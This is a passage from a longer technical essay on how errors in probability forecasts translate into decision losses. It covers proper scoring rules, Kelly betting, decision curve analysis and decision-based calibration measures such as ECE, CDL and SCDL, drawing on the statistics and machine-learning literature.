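Experiments at the University of Texas supported this. Eight paid volunteers sorted dots on a screen into two groups according to position. The groups overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. In one version the centres of the groups were one standard deviation apart, which makes the payoff curve rather flat. In another they were 2.16 standard deviations apart, which makes it much steeper. In some sessions a right answer earned three cents for one group and one cent for the other, so volunteers did best by favouring the three-cent group when in doubt.

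When the curve was steep, the volunteers set cutoffs closer to the best one and earned a larger share of what was possible. For six of the eight, a model in which people stop adjusting the cutoff once the slope falls to a certain level fitted the results better than a model in which they use the same cutoff in both versions.

Flatness was only part of the explanation. The volunteers did better when one group was three times as common than when it paid three times as much, although the best cutoff was the same in both cases. The researchers attributed this to people wanting to be right as well as to earn money. Favouring a more common group achieves both, but favouring a group that pays more and is no more common means getting more answers wrong.

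A follow-up with 140 students used invented diseases and compared different kinds of feedback. Students who saw what the best possible policy would have earned improved over time, while those who saw what a perfect answer would have earned stayed at about the same level.

An error that does little harm can survive for a long time, even among people who are paid to get rid of it, and may then turn up in a setting where the same error does more harm.

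### When cases bunch together

Winterfeldt and Edwards were too optimistic in concluding from their results that getting probabilities exactly right is unimportant. They thought the world holds together as well as it does because even major stupidity by decision makers produces only minor losses, but their calculations assume smooth payoffs and probabilities that aren't bunched where errors do more harm.

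With a threshold of 5%, reporting probabilities three points too low loses 9 units per 1,000 cases if the cases are spread evenly over the whole range. If all the cases lie between 5% and 8%, as in the earlier example, the loss is 300 units. For small errors, the loss is proportional to the density of cases around the threshold, to F + M, and to the square of the error.

Even the square of the error can be a poor guide to the loss. Suppose all 1,000 cases have a true probability of 7.9%. If the system reports probabilities 2.8 points too low, it gives 5.1%, which is still above the 5% threshold for acting, so the decision maker acts and loses nothing. With an error of three points, the reported probability drops to 4.9%, the decision maker doesn't act in any of the cases, and the loss is 580 units. An evaluator who tested only the system with the 2.8-point error would have no warning of this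 loss.

Bunching very close to the threshold does much less harm. If all 1,000 cases lie between 4.9% and 5.1%, the total loss can't exceed 20 units, however bad the reports are, because the two choices are almost equally good in every case. The loss is greatest when cases bunch at a distance from the threshold just smaller than the error.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, put this into a general form for yes-or-no classifiers whose two kinds of mistake are equally bad. They assume that the share of cases within a distance d of the 50% threshold is at most C × d^α, leaving out cases exactly on it, where the choice makes no difference. The number α describes how quickly cases thin out near the threshold. If no estimated probability is off by more than δ, the classifier's extra errors, compared with the best possible rule, are at most

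2C × δ^(1 + α)

An even spread has α = 1, so halving the error in the probabilities cuts this limit to a quarter. With α = 2, cases become scarce near the threshold, and the limit falls to an eighth. With α = 0, which puts no restriction on where the cases lie, halving the error only halves the limit. If no cases lie within some distance of the threshold, errors smaller than that distance change no decisions.

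Researchers had conjectured that a classifier's extra error rate could shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Using the same reasoning, Audibert and Tsybakov proved that a classifier that estimates probabilities and then applies a cutoff can beat this rate when few cases lie near the cutoff. Its choices improve faster than its probability estimates, which still improve at the ordinary pace.

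### Payoffs with an edge

Some payoffs change suddenly. Suppose a traveller's drive to the station takes anywhere from 15 to 25 minutes, with every time in between equally likely, and a train leaves once an hour. The traveller wants to wait on the platform as little as possible. Allowing 25 minutes is best, with an average wait of five minutes. Allowing 26 raises the average to six minutes, but allowing 24 raises it to ten, because one time in ten the traveller misses the train and waits almost an hour for the next one.

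This curve has no flat stretch at the top. Allowing one minute too few adds five minutes to the average wait, and allowing two minutes too few adds ten, so the loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square. Allowing too many minutes adds a fifth as much waiting as allowing too few by the same amount. If very long drives became gradually rarer instead of stopping abruptly at 25 minutes, the top of the curve would be rounded again, and very small errors would add little to the average wait.

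When estimating a quantity near a threshold, such as a deadline, a weight limit or an overdraft, it is important to know which side of the threshold the errors fall on, because their average size can be very misleading.

### Stakes that compound

So far each decision's payoff has been separate from the next one's. When people reinvest what they win, losses multiply. Consider a bet that pays even money and that the bettor wins 60% of the time. The bettor makes it over and over, staking the same fraction f of their current wealth each time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so over a long run the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

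0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is greatest when f is 20%. In general, for an even-money bet with a chance q of winning, the best stake is 2q − 1, a rule that the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. A bettor who follows the rule with the wrong probability stakes the wrong amount:

| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
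| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 55% | 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 60% (correct) | 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 65% | 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 60% | −8.1% | 0.0002 |

This curve is also flat at the top. A bettor who believes 61% ends up with about 7.3 instead of 7.5. But the bet gains only 2% a time at best, and a ten-point error is enough to wipe out that gain. A bettor who believes 70% is right that the bet is good, but still slowly loses money on it. A bettor who believes 80% typically loses nearly everything within 100 bets.

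Overconfidence also becomes worse than underconfidence. A bettor who underestimates their chances gives up at most the 2% growth, by not betting, but one who overestimates them can lose almost everything. Staking half of what Kelly's rule recommends gives up only about a quarter of the growth, so a bettor who doubts their probability estimate has good reason to stake less.

Whether the error causes a loss or a gain, and how large it is, depends on how the payoff is measured. Measured in money, staking 40% has a higher expected return than staking 20%, at 8% per bet instead of 4%. After 100 bets, the average wealth of a large crowd of bettors staking 40% would be about 2,200 times what they started with, because a few would have won unusually often, but more than half would have less than they started with. An evaluator who scored the 70% belief by expected money would find that the error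 had made the bettor better off.

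## What a scoring rule assumes about decisions

The clinic, the card company and the fruit grower all have different thresholds, and a developer often doesn't know who will use a system's probabilities. One solution is to average the decision loss over all thresholds. The Brier score and every other proper scoring rule are averages of this kind, and they differ in how much weight they give each threshold.

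### The Brier score as an average loss

Suppose a system reports p when the truth is q. A decision maker with threshold t loses (F + M)|q − t| if t lies between p and q, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that F + M is 2 for everyone, so that someone with a 5% threshold loses 0.1 from a false alarm and 1.9 from a missed case, while someone with a 50% threshold loses 1 from either. If people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their average loss is the area under 2|q − t| between p and q. This is a triangle with a base of |p − q| and a height of 2|p − q|, so

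∫ 2|q − t| dt = (p − q)²

The right-hand side is the excess Brier score, the part of the expected score that comes from the error. When the assistant said 60% and the true chance of rain was 95%, it misled every user with a threshold between those figures, but not the commuter, whose threshold was 50%. The misled users are 35% of the population and lose 0.35 each on average, so the average loss across all users is 0.1225.

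An evaluator can do the same calculation without knowing q. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does it from a single outcome. If the forecast is x and the day stays dry, everyone with a threshold t below x has prepared unnecessarily and loses 2t. These losses add up to x², the Brier penalty for a dry day. If it rains, the losses of everyone with a threshold above x add up to (1 − x)², the Brier penalty for a rainy day.

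The cost model that Flores and colleagues use gives one possible reason for F + M to be the same for everyone. Suppose an illness does a patient 1 unit of harm, and a treatment that prevents it does c units of harm to anyone who takes it. A false alarm then does c units of harm. A missed case does 1 − c, because the patient falls ill but is spared the treatment. The two always add up to 1, and the threshold is c. The Brier score therefore suits a population who agree on how bad the illness is, but whose dislike of the treatment is spread evenly from none to as much as their dislike of the illness.

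Other populations need different weights. Suppose people agree on how bad a false alarm is (F) but disagree on how bad a missed case is (M). F + M equals F/t, where t is the probability threshold for acting, so someone with a 5% threshold has ten times as much at stake as someone with a 50% threshold. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked language models by Brier score, they gave these two people equal weight.

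### Schervish's theorem

The statistician Mark Schervish proved the general result in 1989, extending work that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper if and only if the excess expected score for reporting p when the truth is q is

∫ |q − t| w(t) dt, taken over the thresholds between p and q

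for some weight w(t) that is never negative. If every range of thresholds has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, which means that only an honest report gets the best expected score.

One half of this holds because acting on the true probability is best at every threshold, so reporting q minimises every loss in the average. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of the other half. A forecaster who believes the chance is t could report very slightly more. That would worsen the score if the event doesn't occur and improve it if it does. For honest reporting to be best, the two effects must cancel out on average, so the worsening and the improvement must be in the ratio t to 1 − t. This is also the ratio of F to M for a person whose threshold is t. Moving a report past t therefore changes the score in the same way that it changes that person's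 costs, and w(t) is the size of the change.

Some reasonable-looking measures of error fail this test. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely minimises the expected absolute error, |p − y|, by reporting 100%, and no set of weights on thresholds produces that score. Counting wrong answers does correspond to a set of weights, with all the weight on the 50% threshold. It is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 51% and 99% get the same score.

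The link between scores and decisions also holds for choices with more than two options. When payoffs are bounded, the payoff from following a forecast is itself a proper score, and every bounded proper score comes from some such decision. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) uses this equivalence, which lets researchers define a worst case over all decisions.

### The logarithmic score and extreme thresholds

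The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.105 if the event occurs and 2.303 if it doesn't. Its weight is

w(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t))

The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. Thresholds from 1% to 10% have as much total weight as those from 23% to 77%.

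The weight grows without limit towards 0% and 100%, so the logarithmic score is infinite if something happens that the forecaster had called impossible. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the rule implies "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", a value judgement he found unacceptable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues quote him in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) and show the rule's effect on forecasts of solar flares. A Korean forecast had a slightly better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite.

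Some people do have this much at stake near the extremes. For a bettor who follows Kelly's rule on an even-money bet, the excess logarithmic score equals the growth lost per bet. Both are 0.020 for someone who believes 50% when the truth is 60%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this connection with simulated bets. In one, betting on the average of several forecasts fell short of the best possible growth by 0.0891 bits per round (a bit is the logarithmic score for a report of 50%). Adding up the decision losses at every threshold, with the logarithmic weights, gave the same figure.

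### A large error that does less harm

Each score reflects a particular spread of thresholds, so it can rank two forecasters in the wrong order for a user whose threshold is known. Suppose half of 1,000 cases have a true probability of 2% and the other half 60%. Forecaster A reports 6% and 60%, which is four points too high on the low-risk cases. Forecaster B reports 2% and 35%, which is 25 points too low on the high-risk cases. The average excess Brier score is 0.0008 for A and 0.0313 for B, about 39 times as high.

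For a user with a threshold of 5%, a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 19. Forecaster A leads this user to act on all 500 low-risk cases. The false alarms add a loss of 490, and catching the ten real cases avoids a loss of 190, so the decision loss is 300. Forecaster B's 35% is far too low but still well above 5%, so the user makes the right choice in both groups.

Here are the decision losses for other users, keeping F + M at 20:

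| Threshold | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Loss from using A | Loss from using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 300 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Forecaster A harms only people with thresholds between 2% and 6%, and B only those with thresholds between 35% and 60%. B's worse Brier score correctly reflects the greater harm it does over the whole range of thresholds. But that is little use to a clinic where every decision has a threshold of about 5%, since only A does harm there.

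Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't fix this. It gives more weight to low thresholds, which lowers the ratio from 39 to about 7, but A still comes out ahead because the band in which it does harm is only four points wide.

### Choosing the weights

An evaluator who knows roughly where the thresholds lie can build a score around them. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed a family of weights with two adjustable numbers:

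w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score (apart from a constant factor), and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. When both are positive, the average threshold under these weights is α/(α + β), and the weights concentrate around it as α + β grows. For a threshold of 25%, Buja and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 3. For the clinic's 5%, α = 1 and β = 19 would be reasonable. With those weights, the ranking of the two forecasters reverses, and A's excess score is more than 100 times B's.

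The same weights can also be used in training, to make a model most accurate near the threshold that matters. Buja and colleagues expected this to help simple models most. A formula that only adds up weighted inputs usually can't fit the true probabilities everywhere, so it matters where it fits well. More flexible models can fit well over more of the range, so they should benefit less.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change how forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013), Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had forecast the answers to the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The correlation between the Brier ranking and the logarithmic ranking was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The person who came third on the Brier score came last on the logarithmic score because they had made extreme forecasts that turned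 out wrong.

A second comparison used 624 people, a much larger sample than the first comparison's ten. Under the Brier score, the average of everyone's forecasts beat 519 of them, a typical "wisdom of crowds" result. Under a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which mostly penalises giving a low probability to something that happens, the average beat only 333. A "yes" outcome usually meant a change, such as a new conflict or a new leader. The average forecast was good at predicting that things would stay the same but did badly when they changed.

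Merkle and Steyvers suggest first setting α/(α + β) according to how bad one mistake is relative to the other, then choosing α + β according to how certain that comparison is. In their data, the choice of α + β made little difference when α/(α + β) was between 0.2 and 0.8, but more when it was extreme. In many safety decisions, one mistake is far worse than the other, so an evaluator would need to choose α + β most carefully for those.

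Bunching the weights tightly around one threshold leaves forecasters almost no incentive to be accurate away from it. With α = 30 and β = 90, the threshold is still about 25%, but a forecaster who always says 85% gets practically the same score as one who always says 50%. The rule is still strictly proper, but a user with a different threshold may make worse decisions because the incentive there is so weak.

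### Plotting the loss at each threshold

An evaluator can also leave the weights open and plot the average loss against the threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this plot a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper scoring rule and for every user. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. With F + M fixed at 2, the height of the curve at 50% is the error rate and the area under it is the Brier score.

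In the solar flare data, the American forecast had a lower curve than the Korean one at every threshold, so the choice between them doesn't depend on costs. Forecasters A and B would have identical curves except in two places, with A worse in one and B worse in the other. Ehm and colleagues also extend the method to forecasts of amounts, such as average wind speed, where the threshold is the price of an investment whose revenue depends on the amount.

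Chris Drummond and Robert Holte's cost curves, published in 2006, plot expected cost against a single number that combines the cost ratio with how common the outcome is. This lets one chart cover changes in either, but it makes different situations look the same. A disease that affects 5% of people, with missed cases 19 times as bad as false alarms, gets the same value as a disease that affects half of them, with both mistakes equally bad. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises this ambiguity. Its method holds the cost ratio fixed and averages over how common the outcome might be, which would suit a hospital that knows its costs but not its future mix of patients.

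Medical researchers mostly use *decision curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots a model's *net benefit* at each threshold:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of treated patients who needed treatment, and FP (false positives) is the number who didn't. The last factor converts unneeded treatments into the same units as needed ones. At a 5% threshold it is 1/19, so 19 unneeded treatments cancel out one needed treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that researchers compare the result with the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

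If the 1,000 cases above were patients, a doctor using B's forecasts at a 5% threshold would treat 500 people, 300 of whom needed it. The net benefit is 0.300 − 0.200/19, or 0.289. A doctor using A's forecasts would treat all 1,000, 310 of whom needed it. The net benefit is 0.274, the same as treating everyone without using A. The difference of about 0.016 is the earlier decision loss of 300, divided by 1,000 patients and by 19, the loss from a missed case.

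Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, stress that the method needs no outside data on costs or preferences, because the threshold already implies how to weigh false positives against missed cases. Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. The method gives a direct answer when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 article on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models of prostate cancer risk. One was better at telling patients with cancer from those without but was imperfectly calibrated, and those two facts don't determine which model a clinic should use.

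### Averaging over a plausible range

In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score is a poor guide to clinical usefulness because it averages over cost ratios that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the average, restricting it to a plausible range. The calculation is simple. An evaluator moves any report outside the range to the nearest end of it and computes the Brier score as usual. The evaluator then subtracts the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range. (The result is twice the average loss when F + M is 1, which makes no difference to rankings.)

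They tested this on breast cancer prevention. Doctors offer tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. One of their models had been tuned to a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the three other models. Across thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, however, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs, so an evaluator using the ordinary score would have rejected the best model for this decision. Moderate changes to the range didn't affect the ranking.

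Few researchers evaluate classifiers like this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found proper scoring rules in fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. At two of the conferences, more than half used accuracy, which puts all the weight on a 50% threshold. At the third, a health conference, the most common measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

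David Hand showed in 2009 that the AUC of a calibrated model is also an average over thresholds, but its weights depend on how the model's own scores are distributed. Comparing two models by AUC can therefore mean weighing missed cancers against false alarms differently for each model, although the harm of missing a cancer is the same whichever model a hospital buys. The AUC makes more sense when a hospital has limited beds and only needs to rank patients by priority.

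### Is accuracy worth anything apart from its uses?

Philosophers have argued about whether scoring should be based on decisions. In *accuracy-first epistemology*, accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs, and rules such as the probability axioms follow from it. James Joyce argued in 1998 that for any set of probabilities that violates the axioms, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate however things turn out. He intended the argument not to rely on practical benefits.

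Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, points out that the argument works only if the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, which is hard to justify by thinking about accuracy alone. Suppose we draw a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If we measure error by absolute distance, someone who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total error of 1, whichever ball we draw, while someone who correctly gives each a third has a total error of 4/3. Absolute distance is therefore plainly unsuitable, even though it seems a natural way to measure inaccuracy. Even if we insist on strictly proper scores, there are infinitely many of them.

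Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to answer both problems. People usually don't know which decisions a belief will feed into, so they can value it by averaging over the decisions they might face. The weight at each threshold is the chance of facing it multiplied by the expected stakes. Whether the risk of a house fire is 1% or 0.01% affects how much insurance to buy, so low thresholds should get a lot of weight, as they do in the logarithmic score. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects no decision, so the weight should eventually fall as thresholds get closer to zero, which the logarithmic score's weight never does.

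The weights also affect which evidence is worth getting. Suppose a fan thinks their team has a 50% chance of having won. They can either find out who was pitching, which would move the probability to 75% or 25%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. The first option is better on the Brier score, with an expected score of 0.1875 against 0.2. The second is slightly better on the logarithmic score, at about 0.55 against 0.56.

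One objection is that some beliefs seem defective whether or not anyone will act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) opens with someone who believes both that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. We judge this irrational without asking what depends on it. Levinstein's approach gives very little weight to a belief about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because hardly anyone will ever bet on it. A person who thinks truth matters for its own sake will find that unsatisfactory, and Levinstein allows that there may be a good defence of proper scores that doesn't mention decisions.

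People with different goals may reasonably act differently in the same situation. *Epistemic Value and the Jamesian Goals* objects that an epistemology modelled on such choices can't give them the same freedom over what to believe. This suggests that valuing beliefs isn't much like valuing actions.

Proper scoring rules fit that observation well. The best report under every strictly proper rule, whatever its weights, is the true probability. A surgeon and a gambler with the same evidence should therefore give the same probability, however different their stakes. But they can still disagree about which of two flawed forecasters is better. Even someone who values accuracy for its own sake has to choose a scoring rule before choosing between A and B, because "more accurate" has no single meaning without one.

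## Measuring calibration by lost payoff

The hedging forecaster in the umbrella example had a high expected calibration error (ECE) but did not harm someone with a 50% threshold. In a version by Hu and Wu, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second. Every forecast is 20 points off, so the ECE is 0.2, but someone with a 50% threshold again loses nothing.

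People with other thresholds, such as 30%, do lose. Scoring rules average the losses of all these users, whereas Hu and Wu use the largest loss of any one user.

### The worst-off user

Their measure is the *calibration decision loss*, or CDL. It is the largest average gain per decision that any user could get from replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of the event when that forecast is given (here, replacing 40% with 20% and 60% with 80%). Users can have any number of options, but their payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the payoffs could make the loss arbitrarily large.

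In this example, the worst-off user has three options. Two of them, one suited to rain and one to dry weather, give a payoff of 1 if they match the weather and 0 if they don't. The third, wearing a raincoat, gives 0.61 either way. The raincoat is the best choice when the chance of rain is between 39% and 61%, so this user wears it every day and gets 0.61. With the correct forecasts they would never wear it and would get 0.80, so they lose 0.19. As the raincoat's payoff falls toward 0.60, the loss approaches 0.20. No user can lose more than that, so the CDL is 0.20, the same as the ECE.

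CDL builds on *swap regret*, an idea from game theory. This is how much more someone could have earned if, looking back, they had consistently replaced one action with another, such as taking an umbrella on every day they left it at home. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever their payoffs. CDL is the largest swap regret that any user could have. (The raincoat wearer shows a complication. No single replacement for the raincoat would help, because they wore it on both kinds of day. Hu and Wu therefore let the replacement depend on the forecast, and prove that this doesn't change the maximum over all users.)

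### What a low ECE guarantees

Hu and Wu show that the two measures limit each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The upper limit fits the earlier result that an error can't reduce the payoff by more than (F + M)|p − q|. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payoff lost to a false alarm, F, and the payoff lost to a missed case, M, are each at most 1. The lower limit comes from a user whose payoff is 1 minus the Brier score. This user's loss from miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is at least the square of the average gap.

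If a system has an ECE of 0.01, no user loses more than 0.02 per decision, and some possible user loses at least 0.0001. Hu and Wu give an example near each end of this range. In the first, it rains every day and the forecaster always says 99%. The worst-off user has a threshold just above 99% and loses about 0.01. In the second, there are 100 equal groups of days, with rain on 0% of days in the first group, 1% in the next, and so on up to 99%, and every forecast is one percentage point too high. The ECE is again 0.01, but any one threshold falls between the forecast and the true frequency of rain in only one group, so the errors change at most 1% of that user's choices. The CDL is 0.0002, about a fiftieth of the CDL in the first example.

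These limits are less reassuring when one mistake is much worse than the other. For the clinic with the 2% threshold, F + M is 50, so an ECE of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 500 per 1,000 patients. That is as much as the clinic lost when the assistant reported 1% instead of 3%.

A limit on ECE also leaves room for manipulation. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a designer who wants users to act in a certain way and is allowed a small calibration error. When the designer cares only about what users do, the best policy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and be accurate in between. Suppose a company earns money from each hospital visit, and every patient's true risk is 1.5%. If the company reported 2.1%, the clinic would send every patient to the hospital. The ECE would be only 0.006, but the clinic would lose 250 per 1,000 patients.

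### Doing at least as well as the base rate

An earlier, less demanding measure, from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), compares a forecaster with one who always states the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the outcome. The U-calibration error is the most that any user could have gained by switching to that constant forecast.

A forecaster can have zero U-calibration error without being calibrated. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 75% on half of the days and 25% on the other half. It rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days, so the base rate is 50%. Users whose threshold for taking an umbrella is between 25% and 75% make the right choice every day. Those with lower thresholds always take one and those with higher thresholds never do, as they would if they heard 50% every day. Nobody would gain by switching to the base rate, so the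 U-calibration error is zero. The CDL, however, is 0.25. Someone whose raincoat gives a payoff just above 0.75 would wear it every day, but with correct forecasts they could get the full payoff of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose the weaker standard partly because forecasters can reach it quickly. They consider a forecaster who makes a prediction every day, knows nothing about the users, and may face the worst possible sequence of weather. This forecaster can make the U-calibration error after T days shrink in proportion to 1/√T, a rate no method can guarantee for ECE. Hu and Wu later found a method that nearly matches that rate for CDL, so forecasters can reach the stronger guarantee almost as quickly.

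### Protecting a named set of users

CDL and U-calibration cover every possible user. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose that a model provider instead state which users it is protecting. Their example is a company that sells one model for diagnosing skin diseases to many healthcare providers, which offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently.

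A model is *decision calibrated* for a set of users if each user can correctly calculate their average loss from the forecasts alone, whether they decide in their own way or as any other member of the set would. No member would therefore do better on average by deciding as another does. Knowing the loss in advance also helps a hospital that may never learn what happened to all its patients.

Decision calibration is in one respect stricter than requiring no lost payoff. Someone with a 50% threshold who hears forecasts of 40% and 60% expects their choices to match the weather on 60% of days, but they actually match it on 80%. This person loses no payoff by following the forecasts, yet the forecasts aren't decision calibrated for them.

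Checking calibration takes much less data when the users of the forecasts are specified. With ten possible diseases and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and checking full calibration means measuring how often each disease occurs for every forecast the model uses. Zhao and colleagues prove that the task becomes manageable if users choose among a limited number of actions. Their method for correcting forecasts improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

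They also show that one of the older kinds of calibration, where a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated, is enough for someone who either accepts the answer or says "I don't know", and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad. It isn't enough for a doctor who would much rather mistake a harmless mole for a cancer than the reverse.

### Estimating the loss from a sample

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the true frequency behind each forecast, but in practice they have to estimate it from a sample. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure *actionable* if a low value guarantees that people who use the forecasts won't lose much, and *testable* if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from limited data. ECE and CDL are actionable but, in general, not testable.

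The difficulty arises when forecasts can take any value. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. However large the sample, no two forecasts are the same, so each has a single outcome and an apparent frequency of 0% or 100%. With hindsight, a user could have got a perfect Brier score by reading one forecast as "dry" and a nearly identical one as "rain". The CDL of the sample is therefore at least 1/9, although the forecaster's real CDL is zero.

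This rules out an ideal measure. To protect every user who takes forecasts exactly at face value, a measure would have to be at least 1/9 on these samples, but to be testable it would have to approach zero as the samples grew.

Evaluators can test ECE for a forecaster that uses only a few values, such as multiples of 10%. For other forecasters, they put similar forecasts into groups, but the result can depend on where the groups begin and end. Hartline and colleagues imagine a forecaster that says 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the rest, when it always does. If one group runs from 45% to 55%, the ECE is zero. If the groups split at 50%, the ECE is 0.50. Someone with a 50% threshold gets every day wrong, so the CDL is 1, the highest possible value.

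Some measures avoid this sensitivity to grouping. One is the *distance to calibration*, the average amount by which the forecasts would have to change to be calibrated. It is testable, but here it is only 0.0001, because changing every day's forecast to 50% would be enough. The person who is always wrong would therefore get no warning from it.

Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts makes them safer to use. If the distance to calibration is ε, the right amount of noise reduces both ECE and CDL to around √ε. No method that adjusts forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better rate. In the example, √ε is 0.01. Randomly moving each forecast by up to one percentage point makes the two kinds of day almost indistinguishable, which lowers the ECE from 0.50 to about 0.01. Less noise would leave more of the reversed pattern, and more noise would move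 the forecasts further from 50%. The unlucky umbrella user now gets about half the days right instead of none.

### Restricting the comparison or rounding the forecast

Rossellini and colleagues compare the forecasts with fewer alternatives, considering only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. They point out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, yet CDL allows corrections that strange.

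To compute their measure, *cutoff calibration error*, the evaluator adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts within every possible range of forecasts. For each range, the evaluator takes the absolute value of the total and divides it by the number of cases in the whole sample. The largest result is the cutoff error. If F + M is 1, no user with a single threshold can gain more than twice this amount from an order-preserving correction. The forecaster who says 50.01% and 49.99% has a cutoff error of 0.25, so this measure does detect the miscalibration.

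The guaranteed precision is rather loose. With 95% confidence, an estimate from 10,000 forecasts is within about 0.22 of the true value, and one from a million is within about 0.02. Estimates seem to be much more precise in practice. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues with 1,000 forecasts each, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.015.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) works out more generally which restrictions on corrections to the forecasts make the loss testable. Requiring corrections to keep the forecasts in order is enough, but requiring only that they be smooth, so that similar forecasts change by similar amounts, is not. A smooth correction can still cross a user's threshold many times by a tiny amount, and every crossing changes a choice.

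Their results also support a common correction called isotonic regression, which replaces forecasts with observed frequencies while keeping them in order. With enough data, a single set of forecasts corrected this way does nearly as well for each user as the order-preserving correction that is best for that user. Platt scaling, a popular alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it leaves forecasts miscalibrated no matter how much data there is.

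Bairaktari and colleagues object that allowing only changes that keep forecasts in the same order means making assumptions about a forecaster's errors that are hard to check. Contrary to what they say, this restriction would still catch overconfidence and underconfidence, since changing 40% to 20% and 60% to 80% keeps the order. It can miss errors when a forecaster's higher forecasts go with lower chances.

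Their solution is for users to round forecasts before acting. On a grid of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a forecast of 37% becomes 50% with a probability of 48% and 25% otherwise, so it stays the same on average. Many forecasts then share each value, so the evaluator can estimate how often the event happens at each one. Doubling the number of steps in the grid halves the possible rounding error but never lowers the calibration loss measured on the grid. The *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, or SCDL, balances the two. For each grid with 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, the evaluator takes the larger of the step size and the calibration loss on that grid. The SCDL is the smallest of these values, and users round to the grid that gives it. Anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 who rounds to that grid has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL.

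The estimation error of SCDL shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with this kind of guarantee can beat 1/√T. The error of grouped ECE shrinks only as fast as T^(−1/3). To make the error ten times smaller, an evaluator needs about 1,000 times as many forecasts for grouped ECE, but only a little over 100 times as many for SCDL.

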